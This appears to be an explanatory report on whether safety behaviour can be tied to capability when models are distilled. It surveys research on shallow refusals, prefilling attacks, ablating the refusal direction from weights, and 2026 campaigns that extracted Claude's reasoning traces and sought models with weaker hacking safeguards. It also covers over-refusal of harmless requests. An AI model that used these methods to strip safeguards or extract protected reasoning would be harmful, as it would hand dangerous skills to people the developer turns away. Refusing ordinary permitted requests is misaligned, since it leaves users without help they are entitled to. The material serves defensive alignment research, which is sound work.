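# Can safety behaviour be made inseparable from capability in a model's outputs?

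## What would it mean for safety and skill to be inseparable?

In distillation, a developer collects a strong AI model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce answers like those of the stronger one, the teacher. Companies use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and many also train on the outputs of other developers' models. The student learns skills this way, such as writing code, but it may not learn the teacher's safety behaviour, such as declining to help someone build a weapon. If it doesn't, the sk/ills become available to people whom the teacher's developer would have turned away. The question for that developer is whether it can shape the teacher's outputs so that nobody can learn the skills from them without also learning the safety behaviour.

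### How a model acquires skills and refusals

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, and training means adjusting them.

Training happens in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge of languages, facts and programming this way. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of example conversations, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.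 The grader can be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a second model that has learned which replies people prefer.

A refusal is a reply that declines a request because carrying it out could do harm. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train models to refuse. After pretraining, they apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or direct preference optimisation (a simpler method that uses pairs of better and worse replies), until the model declines harmful requests.

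Some safety behaviours, such as refusals, are conditional and appear only on certain inputs. Others are dispositions, which are general tendencies that show across many tasks, such as checking before an irreversible step. A student model may copy one kind from its teacher and miss the other. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained students on correct answers to science questions from teachers with different attitudes to risk. The students' readiness to accept a risk of human harm generally moved towards their teacher's, but their compliance with harmful requests followed no consistent pattern.

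The leading models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. In the trace, a model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Traces are valuable as training material because they show a student the steps that lead to an answer, not just the answer itself.

### Text, probability and on-policy distillation

Suppose a teacher has written "Before deleting the folder," and gives the next word a 70% chance of being "check", 25% "confirm" and 5% "list". Text distillation uses only the word the teacher happened to write, say "check", and raises the student's probability for that word. Probability distillation uses all three probabilities and moves the student's towards them.

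In symbols, let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the teacher's reply. Let $P_T$ and $P_S$ be the probabilities that teacher and student give to the next token. Text distillation minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the student finds the teacher's actual words likely. Probability distillation minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

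where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities lie and equals zero only when they match. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) traces the probability version to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and the text version for language models to Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush in 2016. The difference matters a good deal for safety. As Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, put it, text distillation transmits knowledge only through the surface form of the outputs, while probability distillation exposes the teacher's full distribution at every position.

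When the teacher writes the training replies, both methods train the student to continue the teacher's text, but in use the student has to continue its own, including its mistakes. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) gives the standard remedy, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the reply and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token. The sum has the same form as for probability distillation, except that $y$ now comes from the student. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, but *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the teacher guides individual predictions, whereas reinforcement learning can score only the complete attempt.

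On-policy correction can also transfer a teacher's attitudes to a student. Tang and Yen had two student models write their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions while a teacher model only scored them, so the students never trained on the teacher's text. They then tested the students on scenarios that set a business objective against a stated risk of human harm. One student avoided the harm in 35.8% of cases after a harm-avoiding teacher had scored its answers, and in 28.4% after a harm-accepting teacher had.

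An outsider rarely has these options. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at Ai2, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that companies selling access to a closed model do not expose the information that probability distillation needs. The outsider can still ask the teacher to grade a student's attempts in words, but otherwise has only text to work with.

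### Weights, representations and outputs

When people say that safety and skill are linked in a model, they may be making any of three claims.

The claim about weights is that nobody can retrain the network to drop its refusals without also ruining its skills. How well safety behaviour survives further training is called tamper resistance. It matters most when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

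The claim about representations is that the network relies on the same patterns of internal activity to recognise harm as to do the task, so that suppressing the patterns for one would suppress the other. There is evidence against this claim for refusals. König and colleagues built on the finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely governs whether it refuses. They weakened their teacher models' safety by steering against that direction.

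Safety and skill are inseparable in a model's outputs if any model that learns the skill from those outputs also learns the safety. This is by far the hardest version to achieve, because a student model starts from its own weights. Suppose a developer had made the two inseparable in the teacher's weights, so that any tampering with its refusals destroyed its ability to do chemistry. The teacher's solution to a chemistry exercise would still be a page of chemistry, and a student could learn from it without inheriting the mechanism that tied chemistry to refusals in the teacher.

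Someone who tampers with a model's weights must remove safety behaviour that is already there, while an imitator can start with a network that never had it and only has to avoid adding it. The imitator also chooses the questions, so someone who asks only about code will collect thousands of useful replies and perhaps no refusals, and can delete any that appear.

Text can therefore convey some safety behaviour, but only a little. The answers Tang and Yen used to shift their students' attitudes contained no harmful requests or refusals, so something about caution had passed through ordinary solutions to ordinary problems. Making safety inseparable from capability in a model's outputs would have to depend on effects like this, or on caution that a developer deliberately writes into the text.

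### A working definition

Here, safety and skill are inseparable in a model's outputs if every student that gains the skill from those outputs also gains the safety, even after any editing and further training the student's developer can afford.

"Every student" makes the claim universal, so one capable student without caution refutes it, however many others inherit caution. "From them" limits the claim to skill that the student would have lacked without the outputs, which can be hard to trace. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026), Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to build training data for a small document-reading model, runs that model over a large archive, and then trains a third model from scratch on the result. He asks whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT. If it does, the safety would have to survive two rounds of copying, the first through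 a model that only converts documents to text.

The words "can afford" make inseparability a matter of cost, because anyone with unlimited money could train the same skill independently, whatever the outputs were like. A sensible benchmark is the cost of getting the skill some other way. If removing the safety behaviour costs as much, the outputs give the imitator no shortcut. Outputs from which nobody can learn anything also satisfy the definition trivially, so a developer could meet it by making the outputs useless for training, without producing any safe students.

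How strict the definition needs to be depends on who is copying the model. A willing imitator wants the teacher's safety behaviour, as a company does when it distils its own flagship model into a cheaper one. The safety only needs to be transferable through text, and the company can add refusal examples where the text falls short. A careless imitator neither seeks the safety nor removes it. For example, a startup might collect coding transcripts to raise its coding scores, and it will pick up the teacher's caution only if those transcripts contain it. An unwilling imitator tries to remove the safety by filtering the data or by training the student further afterwards. The full definition, including its clause about editing, is needed only for this imitator. A developer may also be willing for some traits and unwilling for others, for example if it wants the teacher's careful habits with files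 but not its refusals.

### Measuring what a student inherits

The inheritance ratio expresses how much of a trait has passed across. It is the change in the student's trait after distillation, divided by the original gap between teacher and student:

$$r = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

Mansurov and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a teacher on questions from GPQA, a test of hard science knowledge, until it scored 64.65%. They then trained a student, which had scored 29.29%, on the teacher's replies to unrelated everyday instructions, and its score rose to 35.86%. The student gained 6.57 of the 35.36 points that had separated it from the teacher, so the ratio is about 0.19. When the trait was instead a habit of refusing only when certain trigger words were present, training the same student on the same kind of text gave a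 ratio of zero.

Researchers already use this measure for skill. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) calls it gap recovery, where 0% means the student has not moved towards the teacher and anything above 100% means it has overtaken the teacher. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that the measure is well defined when the teacher starts ahead, and that a negative value means the student got worse. For safety, the sign of the starting gap matters because a student can start out safer than its teacher. A high ratio then means that the student has picked up the teacher's unsafe behaviour.

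The ratio means little when the gaps are small. König and colleagues used a similar ratio, comparing each student with a control student that had learned from the unaltered teacher. Under their mildest weakening of one teacher, the teacher went from complying with 4 in 100 harmful requests to 5, and its student complied with 7, compared with 6 for the control. That gives a perfect ratio of 1.00, but each gap is only one reply in 100, and König and colleagues mark the ratio as unreliable. Under the strongest weakening, the teacher went from 4 to 92 and the student complied with 60, compared with 6 for the control. The resulting ratio of 0.61 is meaningful because both gaps are large.

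The ratio is most informative when it is measured for both skill and safety. If a teacher started well ahead of a student in both, and the student has a high ratio for skill but a ratio near zero for safety, that is a counterexample to inseparability. High ratios for both don't prove inseparability, because they cover only one student and one dataset, and a different developer might still use the same text to transfer the skill without the safety.

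### The campaigns of 2026

Distillation from other companies' models is old, but it became a political issue in 2026. On 23 February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In it, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee in February.

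Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger figures. This time Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
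| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, though the periods differ too much for the total to serve as a rate.

Reasoning traces were a main target. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. By the summer, the methods had become more elaborate. Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning inside the visible reply. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, opened a new session and induced Claude to turn it back into the full trace. Another laboratory tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different extraction technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj,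 2026), a legal commentary from July, had found no evidence that distillers were obtaining full private reasoning, but these accounts superseded that finding.

Some of the text used for distillation came from conversations that people were having for other reasons. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had logged their customers' exchanges with Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies. A developer therefore cannot count on preparing safer outputs just for imitators, because an imitator may have the reply that a paying programmer received last week. If the developer wants imitators to copy the caution along with the skill, the caution has to be in everyone's outputs.

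Most of what Anthropic reports about these laboratories fits careless imitation. They wanted coding, reasoning and software tool use, and they cleaned the traces to make better training data. Zhipu, however, wanted hacking skill. It gave up on Anthropic's Fable model, which had stronger safeguards in that area, and turned to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. Choosing models to avoid safeguards comes close to unwilling imitation, but it doesn't show that anyone removed refusals from the data.

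Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September it said more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer". It added that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic published no measurements with either claim, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

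Part of the September statement must be true, because many of the safeguards around Claude are not in the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that look for suspicious patterns in requests and block them. It also bans accounts and requires some users to prove their identity. A student model that learns from Claude's replies cannot inherit an identity check, however the replies are written. It is still an open question whether the student inherits the behaviour that training has put into the model itself, its refusals and dispositions. Sokhansanj's complaint still applies to this question. He said policymakers were arguing about the danger without knowing whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away, and he asked for a government body to test it.

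### How much distillation matters

Lambert thinks the alarm is overdone. He says that distillation is standard in the industry and that the abuse lies in the false identities and the jailbreaking (using prompts that trick a model past its restrictions). He points out that Nvidia's Nemotron models derive largely from Chinese open models and that his own group's Olmo models learned from both open and closed ones. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same point from the Chinese side.

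Lambert also doubts that the effect is large. His main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate its own attempts, and another model's text cannot replace these. He also argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, and that copying from a strong teacher sometimes makes a student unexpectedly worse. But he thinks Moonshot and MiniMax collected a substantial amount. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates their total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026) also accepts that a teacher's text gives a student's reasoning a quick start, but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress.

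Both pieces predate the September figures. At Lambert's rate, 190 million exchanges would come to roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens, though many of those exchanges were used for cleaning data and other chores. This greatly weakens the argument from small numbers, even for DeepSeek, but not the argument from reinforcement learning, which does not depend on volume. Anthropic says, again without giving figures, that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had harvested. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that a significant influence on Chinese models was plausible. A Reuters review in November, as summarised in News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), left it uncertain how common the practice is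 and what effect it has.

If Lambert is right that most distillation is ordinary business, then most imitators are either willing to keep the teacher's safety behaviour or careless about removing it. A method of tying safety to capability could then make many students safer even if it failed against determined removal. But if he is also right that students owe most of their ability to their own reinforcement learning, even perfectly inseparable outputs would guarantee less than they seem to, because a student could gain dangerous skills through that training, which the teacher's text wouldn't control.

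## Why can refusals be removed while skills remain?

In the models that researchers have examined most closely, refusal training mainly changes how a reply begins. If the reply starts with an answer instead of a refusal, the model tends to continue much as it would have without the training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Most of the evidence comes from tampering with a single model, so it applies only indirectly to a student trained on that model's outputs.

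### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their chat versions. The base models had only been pretrained, while the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken model. To find where in a reply the base and chat versions differ, they fed both versions the same requests and answers and compared the probabilities each gave to the next token at every position.

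Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ that probability distillation minimises. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $v$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ belongs to the chat version and $Q$ to the base model. Suppose a reply can begin with only two tokens, "I" (as in "I cannot") or "Step" (as in "Step 1"). The chat version gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. Twenty tokens later, the chat version gives two candidate words 0.60 and 0.40 and the base model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence there is about 0.005, some 350 times smaller.

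The real curves had this shape. In both pairs, the divergence between the two versions was high over the first few tokens of the harmful answer and much lower over the rest.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the opening of a reply controls what follows, which a curve like this can't show. They made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal phrase and then continue freely. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each base model answered harmfully.

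| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Starting a base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" produced most of the effect of safety training on harmful requests. This is probably because people who write those words rarely go on to do what was asked, and the base model has learned this from ordinary text. Chat models use the same phrases. Llama-2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

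Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse intervention. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2's chat version went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57%.

### Why training settles for the opening

The probability of a particular harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product of two factors, one for its first token and one for everything after it:

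$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful reply's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The full harmful reply now has a probability of 0.0009, so the model will look safe in any test that simply asks it the question. But anyone who can supply the first token will get the rest of the harmful reply with probability 0.9.

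Ordinary training puts little pressure on the second factor. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores only the model's own attempts. Once these reliably open with a refusal, they almost never open harmfully, so the grader has almost no harmful continuations to penalise. Qi and colleagues had no access to Llama-2's training data or pipeline, so this explanation is inferred from how the methods work, though it fits the curves well.

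### Do base models already know how to refuse?

The result with refusal phrases fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, and human judges found its replies as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* suggested that fine-tuning may be unnecessary, because examples in the prompt can achieve much of the same effect.

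Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of the change is superficial in this sense. They froze a base Llama-2 model except for its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and trained that layer to match the chat version's probabilities. Adjusting this layer can favour some words over others, but it can't change how the rest of the network processes a question. The adjustment recovered the whole safety improvement. On one set of harmful requests, the smaller Llama-2 model's harmful answers fell from 66% to zero, the same rate as the chat version. On school mathematics, the adjustment recovered an average of only 58% of the improvement. In one example, the adjusted model set out a bakery bill in neat steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat version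 got the correct total of 694.

Reweighting the output words could supply all of the measured safety but only part of the mathematical skill, which is the most direct evidence on why refusals are so easy to remove. But training a model in a helpful style doesn't always make it safer. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller base model on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84%. Someone copying a model could get a similar result by carelessly training a base model on mostly helpful replies.

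Researchers have since revised the broader hypothesis. Critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising well beyond the first thousand examples, and that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

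$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that uses } \theta \text{ and scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T.$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the base version of Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics from under 30% to 72.2%.

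In this form the hypothesis holds up well for the first large gain in performance, but the original claim that pretraining supplies almost everything looks too strong. Later training raised the best mathematics score in the experiments with SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 58.4% to 82.8%, although its training data included practice material for the same test. None of the experiments tested refusals.

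Two other papers support the claim about style. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter base model wrote most of each reply, and a much smaller chat model supplied a single word whenever the large model's prediction was uncertain. Those few words narrowed the range of likely continuations to about that of a chat model. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that preference training stays within the range of outputs that supervised fine-tuning has already selected. It is less certain how far this generalises to safety. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that it is still only a hypothesis, and one about particular models, that safety training changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations.

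### Training refusals to go deeper

If the weakness is that training doesn't affect the second factor, a developer can train on it directly. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", each containing a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The model learns to produce the refusal given everything before it. Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They used 256 harmful requests and mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier replies, so that it would keep answering those instructions as before.

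This made Llama-2's chat version much more resistant to attack. With forty tokens of a harmful answer supplied, its rate of harmful replies fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against an attack that searches for adversarial text to add to the request, the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one test and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model became slightly less helpful in general, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove these deeper refusals, raising the rate of harmful replies to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original chat version.

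Their second remedy limits how far fine-tuning can move the early tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training examples. Qi and colleagues multiply the push at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{current}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two models agree, so $\Delta_t = 0$ and the weight is 1. Suppose training then makes a token ten times as likely as it was. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value they chose for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to about 0.02 and learning at that position nearly stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, their value for later tokens, the weight is still about 0.89.

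After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the constrained Llama-2 model gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. It still learned harmless tasks, though it scored 37.4% in mathematics, compared with 41.7% for the unconstrained model. Applying the strict limit to every token, rather than only the opening ones, kept the model safe but cut the mathematics score to 2.1%.

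The constraint works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. A company that fine-tunes its own models on customers' data can apply it, but someone who has downloaded the weights, or who is training a student model to imitate the original, can use the ordinary objective instead.

### Recognising harm deep into a reply

Recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful text gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. A Gemma 2 model with recovery training refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test, while the same model without it almost never refused. The weakness extends beyond small open models. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 tokens of harmful text.

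Zhang and colleagues then found that the models could still detect that the text was harmful. In a chat model's input, a special marker separates the user's message from the model's reply. When the researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful reply, the models often stopped and refused. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

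They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones at the inserted marker. It was over 99.5% accurate in validation. When used as a stop signal, it caught nearly every harmful reply at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with very few false alarms on harmless tasks. Reading the activity at the last ordinary token instead worked less well.

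In shallow alignment, therefore, the model still represents the harmfulness of what it is writing, but in normal generation this information doesn't lead to a refusal. The probe can't show that the information came from safety training, because harmful text may be easy for any capable model to identify. Results from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a student trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model, point that way. The inserted marker was less effective at making it refuse, yet the probe still caught nearly all of the harmful text, so a student can evidently represent harm well without having a strong tendency to refuse.

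Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls the software can switch this safeguard off. A student model trained on the teacher's text wouldn't receive the probe or the mid-reply checks, since they belong to the system around the model.

### Writing the decision down

Recovery training tries to spread safety along the reply. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the opening's strong influence over the rest of the reply. Its model begins each reply with a line assessing what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm. A second line states the decision to comply or refuse, before the model writes its answer. (Reasoning models may make a comparable decision in their traces.) Training rewarded the model when its decision in the last turn was correct for a conversation known to be harmful or harmless, provided that an actual reply followed.

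Ma and colleagues used this against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Averaged over five tests, Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 46.1% to 93.4%. General ability hardly changed, but both models refused more harmless prompts. On one set of prompts that only sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.2% to 26.4%.

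The KL curve also changed shape. When Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions, the divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. They also overwrote the decision to see whether it controlled the answer. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models completely safe on the test, much as a supplied apology had done for Qi and colleagues' base models. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, so training had affected the answer as well as the decision.

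Even so, the protection faded once harmful text followed the decision. It faded gradually for Llama, but the trained and untrained Qwen models ended up at about the same level. Ma and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who can write into the model's reply.

Because the decision is now part of the text, a student model trained on complete outputs would see the assessment and the decision along with the answer. But an imitator who asks mostly harmless questions would collect mostly decisions to comply, and the student could learn to write that line every time without learning when to refuse. An imitator who doesn't want to copy the safety behaviour could even more easily delete the decisions with a simple rule, since they are written in a form that such a rule can read.

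### Would a student copy a deeper refusal?

Shallowness is a reasonable explanation for why refusals can be separated from skill in a single model. But even there, it doesn't follow that deepening refusals would tie them to skill, as the harmful fine-tuning of the recovery-trained Llama showed. For a student, that inference has a more basic problem.

Suppose two teachers give the same answers to harmless questions, but one has shallow refusals and the other has deep refusals. An imitator who uses text distillation and asks harmless questions gets the same training data from both, so the students come out the same. The teachers differ only once a harmful reply is under way, which the imitator never sees. Harmful questions wouldn't reveal the difference either, since both teachers would normally refuse from the first word.

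Real teachers won't match this exactly, but recovery training pushes them towards it. Qi and colleagues trained their model to keep its original replies to harmless instructions, and the better that works, the less the deeper refusals affect ordinary answers. Those answers might still carry some trace of the refusals, since Tang and Yen's students picked up attitudes to risk from correct answers to science questions. Testing the teacher's resistance to attack can't show whether deepening its refusals strengthens this effect.

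Shallow refusals may even be easier to copy. Zhou and colleagues' model learned much of its refusal behaviour from thirteen examples, and Chen and colleagues reproduced a chat model's measured safety by adjusting one layer of its base model. They could also extract this kind of adjustment from a smaller model and apply it to a larger one. This helps an imitator who wants to add refusals, since they can do so easily, but not a careless one whose data contains none. If an imitator doesn't want refusals, the depth of the teacher's refusals matters only if they have the teacher's weights.

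## Are safety and skill represented together inside a model?

Safety and skill are linked inside a model, but probably too loosely for one to protect the other. A model seems to recognise harmful requests with the same general understanding that it uses for everything else. The step from recognising harm to refusing is much narrower, and someone with a chat model's weights can often remove it with little loss of skill. Reasoning models lose more skill when it is removed, and training a model on reasoning can also weaken its refusals. Nearly all of this evidence comes from looking inside single models, so it applies most directly to people who have the weights.

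### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers can mark a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a token's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

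Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. They then subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one:

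$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Repeating this for every layer and several token positions gave many candidates. They kept the one that worked best at stopping refusals when removed and causing them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. To remove the direction from an activation $\mathbf{x}$, they scaled $\mathbf{r}$ to length 1, written $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and subtracted the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along it:

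$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with harmful instructions averaging $(5, 5)$ and harmless ones $(2, 1)$. Then $\mathbf{r} = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful average lies $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ units along this direction, and the harmless average lies 2 units along it. Removing those parts gives

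$$(5, 5) - 7\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6), \qquad (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The two averages now coincide, so later layers can't use the difference between them to determine whether the model refuses. The effect on skill depends on which directions the skill uses. If a later layer does arithmetic using an activation's component along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the value for the harmless average is 1 both before and after the change. If the layer uses the first coordinate instead, the value drops from 2 to 0.8, and the arithmetic suffers. The amount of ability a model loses along with its refusals is therefore a rough guide to how much ability and refusal overlap.

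The overlap looked small in the chat models. These models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but answered many of them with the direction removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows how the edit changed the test scores of the largest model in each family, in percentage points.

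| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

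Researchers have since found that refusal involves more than one direction, though a few directions still have a great deal of control over it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal).

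### Does any part of the network serve only safety?

If safety had its own part of the network, a developer could protect that part while training everything else. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared each base model's weights with those of its chat version and extracted the directions in which the weights had changed most, which other researchers had proposed as a "safety subspace".

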